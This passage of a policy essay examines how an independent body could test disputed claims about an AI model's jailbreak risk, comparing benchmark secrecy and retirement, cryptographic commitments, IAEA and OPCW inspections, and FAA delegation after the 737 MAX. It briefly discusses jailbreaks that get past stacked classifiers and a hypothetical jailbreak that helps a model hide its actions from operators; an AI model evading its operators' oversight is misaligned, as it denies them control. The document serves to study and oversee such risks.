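The US government has classified its own benchmark, which protects it from leakage. But a company that loses its market because of a test it cannot see can reasonably object, because tests contain mistakes. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) cites a check that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. An expert who looked at five of those questions, picked at random, would have had more than a 98% chance of finding a faulty one. Outsiders could not have checked a secret test this way. UK AISI disclosed the set-up mistakes in its own tests, but a developer should not have to rely on the tester to do so.

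A secret test is also no fairer than an open one if only one of the competing developers can see it. Branford and Kraft describe FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems made by the research company Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for it and then used it to advertise its o3 model at the end of 2024. The two companies had agreed to keep their partnership secret until the model's release, so OpenAI's competitors had no way to know that they should question the comparison. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

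Anyone can find errors in an open test and repeat the results. But developers can train on it, deliberately or not, and going by Slater's four weeks, a public cyber test might last only about that long. Publishing tasks built on unpatched flaws would also help attackers.

### Ways to have some of both

The simplest compromise is to publish the kinds of task, the scoring rule, the time limits and some retired examples, but keep the live tasks private. NIST took a step in this direction in July 2026 with its AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

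Private tasks do not stay private for long, however, because testers usually run a commercial model on its developer's servers. Anthropic keeps data from customers' use of Fable 5 for 30 days, so it would have a copy of every task soon after the first run. The body would need either an isolated copy of the model or an agreement that the developer will not look at the records or train on them. Otherwise, it should use each task in only one case.

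A cryptographic commitment can show that the body did not change the tasks after seeing the results:

1. The body puts the tasks and scoring rules in a file, adds a long random string, and runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256. This produces a 64-character code. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the file, or find a different file that gives the same code. The random string stops people from guessing the contents and checking their guesses.
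2. It publishes the code and gives it a case number before testing begins.
3. After it reports, it discloses the file. Anyone can run the hash function again and check that the codes match.

Without the case number, the body could publish several codes and later open only the file with the convenient result. The commitment cannot prove that the tasks were fair, so the parties still need to inspect them afterwards.

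Full disclosure would use up tasks quickly. Detecting a 10-point gain takes about 330 tasks by the earlier calculation, so six cases a year would use nearly 2,000. The body could instead keep a large pool and retire and replace some tasks after each case. If it made a separate code for every task, it could disclose a random sample and keep the rest in use. If the developer's experts checked 60 randomly chosen tasks and found no faults, they could be fairly confident that fewer than about 5% of the set were faulty. A range that takes five months to build is too expensive to discard after one case, so the developer's experts would have to inspect it under a confidentiality agreement.

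Tests without a prepared answer avoid part of the problem because there is no answer key to leak. Zero Energy has no planted route, and FrontierCyber involves looking for undiscovered flaws in real products. The drawback is that a score of zero can mean either that the model missed a solution or that none exists. Until the Astra models solved Zero Energy, nobody could tell from the scores alone whether it had a solution.

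Different laboratories could also write their own versions of a test from the same public specification. If two sets of secret tasks give similar results, the finding is unlikely to come from an error in one of them. UK AISI and CAISI already work together, and UK AISI lists a joint assessment that found the Chinese model Kimi K3 trails the leading closed American models in cyber skills. A joint test is weaker evidence than two separate ones, because an error in a shared task affects both partners' results. If one laboratory had to stop, as UK AISI did after its incident, a separate laboratory could continue the case. The body could check each laboratory by sending it a model whose abilities the body already knew, much as weapons inspectors test their own laboratories.

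### Changing and retiring a test

Someone has to decide when a benchmark is no longer good enough. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that AI companies have little incentive to drop tests on which their models score well, and that a benchmark's creators may want to protect their earlier work. They would therefore also let government agencies, industry groups or public-interest organisations retire a test. This suggests that the technical body should let any developer, government or researcher propose a change, with evidence, and have a panel of independent experts decide. As with the severity scale, changes would apply only to new cases.

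San Joaquin and colleagues give seven criteria for retirement. The right-hand column applies them to hacking tests:

| Criterion | Example in a cyber benchmark |
|---|---|
| Saturation | Every leading model completes the range |
| Contamination | The solutions are in the models' training data |
| Statistical bias | Most tasks involve one type of flaw, so a model good at that type looks good at everything |
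| Errors in the answers | The scorer rejects attacks that work |
| Obsolete task | The target is software that nobody uses any more |
| Invalid assumptions | The network has no defenders, but real ones now respond within minutes |
| Shift in meaning | "Advanced attack" no longer describes the same skills |

The list is meant as flexible guidance, like case law, and sets no thresholds. If test items have leaked or the set of items is unbalanced, a partial update may be enough, but an obsolete task or a wrong assumption usually means retiring the whole test. Whoever retires it should publish the reasons, a timetable, any replacement and advice on how to interpret past results. Developers should be able to appeal to a named contact, get an answer by a set deadline, and argue for an update instead.

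The body could calculate when its benchmark becomes saturated. Suppose it uses 100 tasks and treats a 10-point gain as serious. If the best free alternative completes 83 tasks, a jailbroken model with a perfect score leads by 17 points, but the 95% confidence interval for that lead extends to just below 10. The test can then no longer confirm a serious gain, however dangerous the jailbreak is. It would therefore make sense to replace the test when the alternative reaches about 80%.

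By that rule, Zero Energy still has some use. It can't measure the difference between the Astra models, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that it could still distinguish them from weaker systems. UK AISI plans a new version with two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it. This is a partial update as San Joaquin and colleagues describe it. They recommend putting a version number next to the benchmark's name so that nobody accidentally compares scores from different versions.

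### Linking old scores to new ones

If the body introduces a new version of a benchmark, it can't compare the new scores with earlier ones unless it can convert between them. UK AISI says Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot quantify the difference precisely. The usual solution is to run the same models on both versions.

For example, suppose a model completes 60% of the old tasks and 30% of the new ones. Its odds of success are 1.5 to 1 on the old version (60/40) and about 0.43 to 1 on the new one (30/70), a ratio of 3.5. If the same ratio applies to a later model that completes 50% of the new tasks (odds of 1 to 1), its odds on the old version would be about 3.5 to 1, or a score of 78%.

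This assumes that the new version is harder by the same factor for every model, so the body should use several models and check whether they agree. A model that has memorised the old tasks will make the new ones look harder than they are. Models that always succeed or always fail give no usable odds, so success rates from any of the three models UK AISI has tried on Zero Energy could not link it to its successor. The body should run the old and new versions side by side well before the old one saturates.

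### What benchmarks leave out

Even a well-kept benchmark covers only what its designers thought to include. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to classify 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies that developers must assess under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. About 7% covered everything else on the list, including hacking and help with chemical or biological weapons. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

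Prandi and colleagues chose broad, public question sets and left out coding tests, so their study would not have included a cyber range or a government's private tests. MMLU alone supplied 59% of the questions. The study therefore cannot show that nobody tests for the missing abilities, but it does support their conclusion that public benchmarks alone are not enough to show compliance with the law.

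A technical body would have the same difficulty with an unexpected claim. If someone reported a jailbreak that helped a model hide its actions from its operators, none of those six benchmarks would produce a relevant score, and a hacking benchmark might not either. A new test could take months. Meanwhile, the body would have to rely on the developer's usage logs, any known incidents and experts' attempts to reproduce the behaviour. It would also have to say openly that it had no benchmark result.

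## What does nuclear and chemical weapons inspection show about checking a government's claims?

Weapons inspectors have been testing governments' accusations for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention comply with its ban. In early 2003 the IAEA examined specific American claims about Iraq and found no support for them, but the United States invaded less than two weeks later.

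### How the IAEA makes a fear measurable

Nobody can directly test whether a country is building a bomb, so the IAEA asks a narrower question, which is whether enough nuclear material for one bomb is missing and whether inspectors would notice in time. Countries declare their nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors check the declarations. Under the IAEA's model agreement, accounting for the material is the main method, with seals and cameras as a supplement.

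The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses during manufacture.

The deadlines depend on how quickly a country could turn the material into metal bomb parts. An older edition of the IAEA glossary, from 2001, gives these targets:

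| Material | Time to make bomb parts | Target for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not in used fuel | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA can take longer in countries where it is satisfied that nothing is hidden. Even the strictest target, one month, is a compromise, since a country with everything ready could finish the weapon parts sooner. Some critics also think the threshold quantities are far too high. An analysis on the website of the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center argues for cutting them to about an eighth, or around 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235. But the values are the same in the 2001 and 2022 glossaries, and a government that gets a bad result cannot easily argue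 that the threshold should have been different.

Inspectors do not have to measure everything. Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 5 kg of uranium-235 in each, so a country would have to empty five of them to obtain a significant quantity. The IAEA's basic formula for the number of containers to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

where N is the number of containers, D is the number emptied, and β is the chance of missing the loss that the inspectors are willing to accept. For a 90% chance of detection, β is 0.1 and inspectors must check 37 containers. For a 20% chance they need only five. The 2001 glossary gives 90% and 20% as the IAEA's "high" and "low" levels, and it usually keeps the risk of a false alarm to 5% or less. A country could also take a little from every container, which inspectors can detect only with more precise measurements.

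Between visits, seals and cameras help inspectors establish that nobody has touched the material since they last measured it, so they can still rely on that measurement. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. Some seals log every opening electronically. A broken seal does not prove theft, so the IAEA measures the material again to check whether any is missing.

None of this finds what a country has left out of its declaration. After undeclared nuclear work was discovered in several countries, the IAEA adopted a Model Additional Protocol in 1997. It gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with very clean cloths, which laboratories examine for particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across that can reveal past work. Before entering a site, the team may wipe its own hands and clothing so that the laboratory can tell whether the inspectors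 brought contamination in. AI testers need similar checks on themselves, as UK AISI's set-up mistakes showed.

### The American claims about Iraq

In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm, and inspections began on 27 November, according to a United Nations summary. The IAEA handled nuclear questions, while a separate commission, UNMOVIC, handled chemical and biological weapons and missiles. By the end of February 2003 UNMOVIC had made more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, all without notice, according to a UN report on the news site Scoop.

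On 7 March 2003, 100 days after the inspections began, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported to the Security Council on 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites. His statement, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, addressed the main claims one by one.

Iraq had tried to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. American officials said they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and argued that the specifications were too exact for ordinary rockets. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. IAEA inspectors examined design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples, and interviewed Iraqi staff. They found an explanation for the specifications that didn't involve centrifuges. Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets, and a series of committees had changed them as the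 project struggled. The IAEA also consulted experts in centrifuge manufacturing, and concluded that Iraq was "highly unlikely" to have managed the redesign needed to use the tubes for enrichment.

The uranium claim rested on documents, given to the IAEA by several countries, that pointed to a sale by Niger to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. Both governments denied the sale, which proved little, so inspectors compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with those of genuine letters from Niger's government. They concluded that the documents were not authentic, and outside experts agreed. One American official said, "We fell for it," according to Democracy Now! (2003).

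ElBaradei also reported on magnets that might have been meant for centrifuges. None of the twelve designs Iraq had declared could serve directly in a centrifuge's magnetic bearing. But he thought Iraq probably had the expertise to make suitable magnets, so the IAEA would keep monitoring it. Overall, he concluded that inspectors had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Many of Iraq's purchases, though, including tubes and magnets, had broken UN sanctions.

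After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country with far better access than the inspectors had had. Its final report, in September 2004, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. The group concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes, and it found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. Britain's Butler review, published two months earlier, had reached a different view on uranium. It accepted that the Niger documents were forgeries, but considered the claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa well founded because British intelligence had other evidence about a visit by Iraqi officials in 1999. The Survey Group also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to rebuild his weapons capability once sanctions ended, which inspectors could hardly have learned from examining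 the tubes.

### Why the war began anyway

The nuclear claims were only part of the American case. UNMOVIC still had unanswered questions about chemical and biological weapons, and the American and British governments argued that Iraq had to prove it had disarmed. In January the IAEA had asked for its work to be allowed to "run its natural course" (Scoop's *Security Council Briefed By Chief Un Weapons Experts*), but the two governments were unwilling to wait because Iraq had a history of deceiving inspectors.

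The findings did not change what American officials said in public. On 7 March Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claim about the tubes at the Security Council meeting where ElBaradei had just rejected it. Nine days later Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the IAEA had underestimated Iraq before. Its inspectors had indeed missed a large secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. But a tester's past failures are a reason to check its current evidence, and by March 2003 the IAEA's evidence was detailed.

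The United States, Britain and Spain gave up on a further UN resolution on 17 March 2003, and the invasion of Iraq began on 20 March. Better measurements would probably not have prevented the war. The IAEA's nuclear findings held up, but the agency could not delay a government that was able to act alone and had decided how much doubt it would accept. A report from a neutral AI tester would have had the same limit in June 2026, because the Commerce Department could act without one.

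Even so, ElBaradei's report gave other governments a reason to withhold their support, and because it was public and dated, anyone could compare it with what the Survey Group found. He could contradict the United States because he answered to many governments, whereas CAISI's staff could not easily have contradicted their own Secretary in June.

### How the OPCW tests its laboratories

A laboratory that analyses suspected nerve agent often belongs to a government with an interest in the result. The OPCW guards against bias by testing the laboratories blind, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two "designated" laboratories to analyse samples that inspectors send off site.

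To qualify, a laboratory needs accredited quality standards and must keep passing the OPCW's proficiency tests. The tests cover the preparation and analysis of samples, the chain of custody (a record of who has held each sample) and the written report, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. The OPCW runs separate series of tests for environmental samples, such as soil, and for biomedical samples (OPCW, 2025).

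In each test, one laboratory prepares samples containing chemicals that the participants must identify. According to a presentation by Atas, each participant gets two sets, each with a sample, a control and a "matrix blank", which is the same background material, such as soil, without the added chemicals. The blank shows whether a laboratory is mistaking something in the background material for a weapons-related chemical. A laboratory that reports a relevant chemical that is not there fails the test.

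The OPCW (2023) requires laboratories to score three As, or two As and a B, on their last three tests. They must normally take part in a test at least once a year. A laboratory that does badly may be suspended or lose its status.

In March, the OPCW (2026) listed 29 laboratories, including Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down and two in the United States, one of which belongs to the army. Governments would have little reason to trust each other's defence laboratories, but the grades give them some evidence of competence, and the second laboratory guards against both error and dishonesty. If each of two laboratories had a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a nerve agent, and their errors were independent, both would do so only 0.25% of the time. Their errors would not be independent if someone had contaminated the sample before dividing it.

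In 2018, the OPCW used its designated laboratories to check a British claim about the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury. The British laboratory at Porton Down had identified the poison as a Novichok nerve agent, and Britain asked the OPCW to confirm this. An OPCW team collected its own samples, and the designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The OPCW did not say who had used it. Britain blamed Russia, partly on the basis of intelligence that chemical analysis could not verify.

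An AI body could copy much of this. When it tests its laboratories with models whose abilities it knows, it should include some blanks, which are models that lack the dangerous ability. The OPCW's experience suggests running these tests on a regular schedule, not only after a dispute has begun, with consequences for laboratories that fail.

### The inspection that nobody has requested

The convention also has a procedure designed for direct accusations, the challenge inspection. Its rules are strict:

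- Any member can request an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse.
- The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 governments, has 12 hours to stop a request that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes a three-quarters majority of all the council's members.
- The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. It must let the team inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country.
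- The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if both sides agree.
- The host can protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment or logging off computers. It must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way.

An inspection on this timetable would take about eight days from the team's arrival, less than half the time Fable 5 was offline. Yet no country is known to have requested one since the convention came into force in 1997.

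Governments probably avoid requesting these inspections for several reasons. A request is a public accusation and may reveal what the accuser's spies know. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed, and the suspect may respond with a request of its own. The 108 hours also give a guilty country some time to remove evidence. Defenders of the procedure reply that it may deter cheating without ever being used, which is possible but hard to prove. Governments have instead used less confrontational routes, as Britain did when it invited the OPCW to Salisbury.

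A body that tested AI models only after a formal accusation could be just as idle. Governments and companies would probably use it more readily if it also handled routine cases, so that sending it a jailbreak report did not look like a hostile act.

### Inspectors report and governments decide

ElBaradei reported what his inspectors had found and left the Security Council to decide how to respond. The IAEA generally works this way. Its staff gather evidence and state what they can and cannot verify, and its 35-country Board of Governors decides whether a country has failed to comply with its agreement. The Board can report the country to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

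Iran shows how the two roles work together. On 31 May 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported on possible undeclared nuclear material in Iran. On 12 June the board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in 20 years (*IAEA board demands Iran report uranium stocks, grant inspectors access to facilities*, The Times of Israel). Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the attacks on 22 June.

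A year later, on 10 June 2026, the board adopted another resolution, telling Iran to account for its nuclear material and give inspectors access "without delay". The IAEA recorded 21 votes in favour, 3 against and 10 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to Internazionale's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026). All the members had the same technical report, so their votes also reflected what they thought should happen next. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, objected that the attacks had halted the inspections and that America was now using the consequences as a case against Iran.

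The division of labour lets governments disagree about policy without having to dispute the inspectors' measurements. It only partly protects the inspectors, because a country that expects to be punished for their findings has a reason to keep them out.

### What happens when access ends

The IAEA stopped its work in Iran when the June 2025 attacks began, and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes what followed. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for resuming inspections. By November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities, the IAEA (2025) told its board. On 20 November the board passed a resolution criticising Iran, and Iran cancelled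 the September agreement the same day. New American and Israeli attacks on 28 February 2026 stopped inspections again.

Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. The full amount, at 60% enrichment, contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. The IAEA can no longer give the size, composition or location of Iran's stockpile. The agency also does not know the precise location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the attacks started.

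Satellite images have been a poor substitute for on-site inspection. In February 2026 they showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The IAEA asked for access because the images could not show what was inside the vehicles, but Iran refused again.

In summer 2026, inspectors seemed close to returning. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June on ending their war, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). Inspections have resumed only at the Bushehr power plant, which inspectors visited on 12–15 September. According to a report Grossi sent to member countries on 13 November, Iran insisted that talks on monitoring could not proceed under American threats of further attacks. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot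 proceed* (2026) adds that Iran was also worried about misuse of confidential information on its nuclear programme. IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks of such highly enriched material, and by the time of the report inspectors had missed about 17 months of checks.

On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They pointed out that the IAEA saw no technical obstacle to returning to the damaged sites.

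Without the missing information, nobody outside Iran can reliably rule out that Iran has moved the uranium or is building a weapon, though its absence does not show that either is true. Inspectors will not be able to resolve this uncertainty as soon as they return. Former officials interviewed in Furlong's *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'* expect verifying the stockpile after such a long gap to be difficult.

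### How far the comparison with AI goes

The June dispute resembled the argument over the aluminium tubes. Nobody disputed that the tubes existed or that Fable 5 had produced the output in Amazon's report. The disagreements were about what someone could do with them. The IAEA investigated what the tubes were designed for and whether experts could adapt them for centrifuges. An AI tester would investigate whether Amazon's technique could produce more than the scripts its researchers obtained.

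But nuclear inspectors have the advantage of counting something scarce. Making plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical plant, and if 8 kg leaves a store, an inventory can show the loss. A model's parameters are a computer file, so someone can steal a copy without removing the original, and an inventory would show nothing missing. Nuclear work also tends to leave particles behind even after a clean-up, whereas the evidence of how people have used a commercial model is mostly in the developer's own logs, which the developer can delete.

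AI capability is also harder to measure than the mass of plutonium, because the result depends on the prompts, the tools and how long the tester keeps trying. The IAEA has kept its significant quantities unchanged for over two decades. A threshold for AI capability gain could not last nearly that long, but an AI body could still announce its thresholds before a dispute, as the IAEA does.

AI testers have one large advantage over weapons inspectors because they can copy the evidence. Some laboratory methods destroy the cloth that inspectors used to wipe a surface, and no future visit to Iran can directly measure what was in the tunnels in June 2025. If a developer preserved Fable 5 and its classifiers exactly as they were on 12 June 2026, several laboratories could test identical copies at the same time, or years later. A published hash of the files would let the laboratories check that their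 copies had not been altered, much as a seal helps inspectors detect tampering.

Models usually generate text partly at random, so even identical copies can give different answers to the same prompt. Laboratories should therefore compare success rates over many attempts. Each extra copy also increases the risk of theft. Testing on the developer's own servers would avoid that added risk, but the developer would then have to show that the servers were running the preserved version.

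## What does aircraft certification show about delegated testing and rapid review?

Weapons inspectors gather much of their own evidence, whereas aircraft regulators rely on the manufacturer. The manufacturer runs most of the tests, and its employees often decide, on the regulator's behalf, whether the aircraft has passed. AI regulators would probably have to work in a similar way, since developers have most of the staff and equipment needed to test their models. Aviation has an excellent safety record under this system, but regulators also used it to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, which had a design flaw that contributed to 346 deaths.

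### How an aircraft type is certified

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate once a manufacturer has shown that a design meets the safety rules. There are four main steps:

1. The manufacturer applies. The rules in force on that date normally become the requirements, so neither side can easily change the standard halfway through.
2. The manufacturer writes certification plans, which explain how it will show that the design meets each requirement.
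3. It produces the evidence, from engineering analyses to simulator sessions and test flights.
4. The FAA, or someone it has authorised, checks the evidence and makes a "finding of compliance" for each requirement.

A new version of an existing aircraft gets an amended certificate, and the manufacturer has to reassess only the parts it has changed and the parts those changes affect. Boeing applied to certify the first 737 MAX in June 2012 and got its certificate in March 2017. Some of the requirements for the MAX dated from 1967, when the FAA certified the original 737.

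An AI body could copy the first two steps, which would have given the government and Anthropic an agreed test before their dispute began.

### Where "one in a billion" comes from

The rarer a failure is, the worse its effects are allowed to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits:

| Effect of the failure | Required likelihood | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
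| Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major: possible injuries, much heavier workload for the crew | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in 1 billion or less |

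The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that roughly a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures, and divided the risk equally among them:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000.

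These were rough assumptions. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It also warns that meeting the number isn't enough, and it doesn't allow designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

Nobody could confirm such a low probability by flying the aircraft, because that would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, or more than 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose a sensor gives a dangerously wrong reading once in 100,000 flight hours. If a catastrophe requires two such sensors to fail in the same hour, and they fail independently, the probability is 1 in 10 billion. If one faulty sensor can cause the catastrophe, the probability is 1 in 100,000.

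This calculation does not work for a jailbreak. A model has no separate parts with known failure rates, and its safeguards do not fail independently, since a technique that gets past one classifier may get past the next. Attackers also search for weaknesses, and the FAA's method was never meant to account for them, since it leaves sabotage out of the external events that manufacturers must consider. A jailbreak that works once can also work on every copy of the model, whereas a worn-out part usually endangers one aircraft.

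AI testers can still measure how often known attacks succeed, but FAR.AI's 1,000 failed jailbreak attempts on Fable 5 are far too few to show that the success rate is as low as one in a billion.

Aviation regulators also can't quantify every risk. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex, connected systems may be impossible, so it also looks at how carefully the manufacturer wrote, checked and tested the design. It doesn't consider it feasible to estimate the probability of pilot error, and the 737 MAX showed how much could depend on such errors.

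### What the FAA delegated to Boeing

Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer, such as Boeing, make findings on its behalf. The manufacturer pays them, but in this role they are supposed to act for the FAA. After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA set up an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, with members from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) notes that most aviation authorities delegate in some form because it gives them access to expertise they lack.

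The panel found that the FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing, and delegated more as the project went on. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, and covered five families of airliner.

The documents that the FAA first kept and later handed over included safety documents for the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that was new to the 737. MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines had changed how the aircraft handled.

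The panel believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. It thought even extensive delegation could be safe with proper supervision. But it found signs of "undue pressure" on Boeing's delegated staff, who generally had to try to resolve problems inside the company before taking them to the FAA.

### What the FAA was not told

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds during flight testing. It did not update the certification plans to describe the extension. Information about the system was scattered across several documents and went to different groups at the FAA. Boeing also took MCAS out of the draft manual for flight crews, so the FAA staff who assessed pilot training were not fully aware of it.

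MCAS took its readings from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor was wrong, the pilots were the main protection. Based on FAA guidance for test pilots, Boeing assumed they would respond correctly within four seconds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting that guidance and several showing that pilots could take much longer.

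In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and described the result as "catastrophic". *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found no evidence that Boeing had shared this with the FAA or its customers.

The numerical targets did not expose the problem. Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction as "hazardous", which meant showing a probability of 1 in 10 million per flight hour. To meet that target, it multiplied the chance of a malfunction by 1 in 1,000, the chance that the aircraft would be flying in certain conditions. MCAS itself could therefore malfunction once in 10,000 flight hours and still meet the target. The panel said this way of calculating the probability was not standard.

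On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had also triggered MCAS on the same aircraft the day before, when a third pilot in the cockpit realised that the crew could switch off power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. On 10 March 2019 another faulty sensor reading brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157 people.

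Between the crashes, Boeing and the FAA each reviewed the certification of MCAS and found no breach of the rules. The panel explained that as systems grow more complex, the rules are less likely to cover every situation, so an aircraft can comply with all of them and still be unsafe. Likewise, an AI system can pass every benchmark and still be unsafe because the benchmarks don't cover every situation.

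### The same evidence, different decisions

In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a change to MCAS, the MAX could have more than 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life of about 30 years. It let the aircraft keep flying because it expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and had already reminded pilots how to respond.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure calls this gambling with the public's safety. But if the predicted crashes are spread evenly over the planned 4,800 aircraft, the chance of one before July, when fewer than 400 were flying, was only about 2%. The estimate assumed that one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly. The second crash, three months later, suggests that this figure was much too low.

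Regulators had to decide whether to ground the MAX before anyone had data from the Ethiopian aircraft's flight recorder. By 12 March authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany and several other countries had done so. That evening the FAA said its review showed "no systemic performance issues" and gave no basis for a grounding. It reversed its decision and grounded the MAX the next day, after Boeing presented flight data showing that the two aircraft had moved similarly. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage showing that the wing flaps were up, the position in which MCAS operates.

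The regulators disagreed mainly about what to do while they were uncertain. Most of those that acted early treated two similar crashes of a new aircraft as enough reason to ground it, while the FAA wanted evidence of a common cause. If anything, the FAA had more reason to worry because of its own December forecast. With Fable 5, the US government did the opposite of what the FAA had done, restricting the model first and leaving the technical questions for later.

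### The 2020 reform law

In November 2020, 20 months after the grounding, the FAA approved design changes and new pilot training that let US airlines fly the MAX again. A team of independent experts had evaluated the redesigned flight controls, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the following month. It kept delegation but changed how it works:

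- The FAA must approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, as AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* explains. The law also authorised more than $75 million to strengthen the FAA's technical workforce.
- It is illegal to interfere with those employees' work, for example by putting undue pressure on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*.
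- The FAA cannot delegate the certification of a "novel or unusual design feature" of a critical component (Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification*).

The law also removed a requirement that the FAA, with an exception, "delegate fully" the functions listed in a company's approved manual. Congress amended the delegation rules again in May 2024, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the statute.

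The limit on novel features seems the most useful of these changes for AI. A developer's staff could run routine tests that an outside body had already approved, while the body examined new abilities and new kinds of safeguard. The developer would have to report changes promptly, because MCAS became more dangerous after the FAA first heard about it. The developer's testers would also need a way to contact the body directly, without asking their managers.

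### An investigator outside the regulator

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, is separate from the FAA, so it can blame the regulator as well as the manufacturer. An AI body with similar independence could find fault with a government whose own claim was in dispute.

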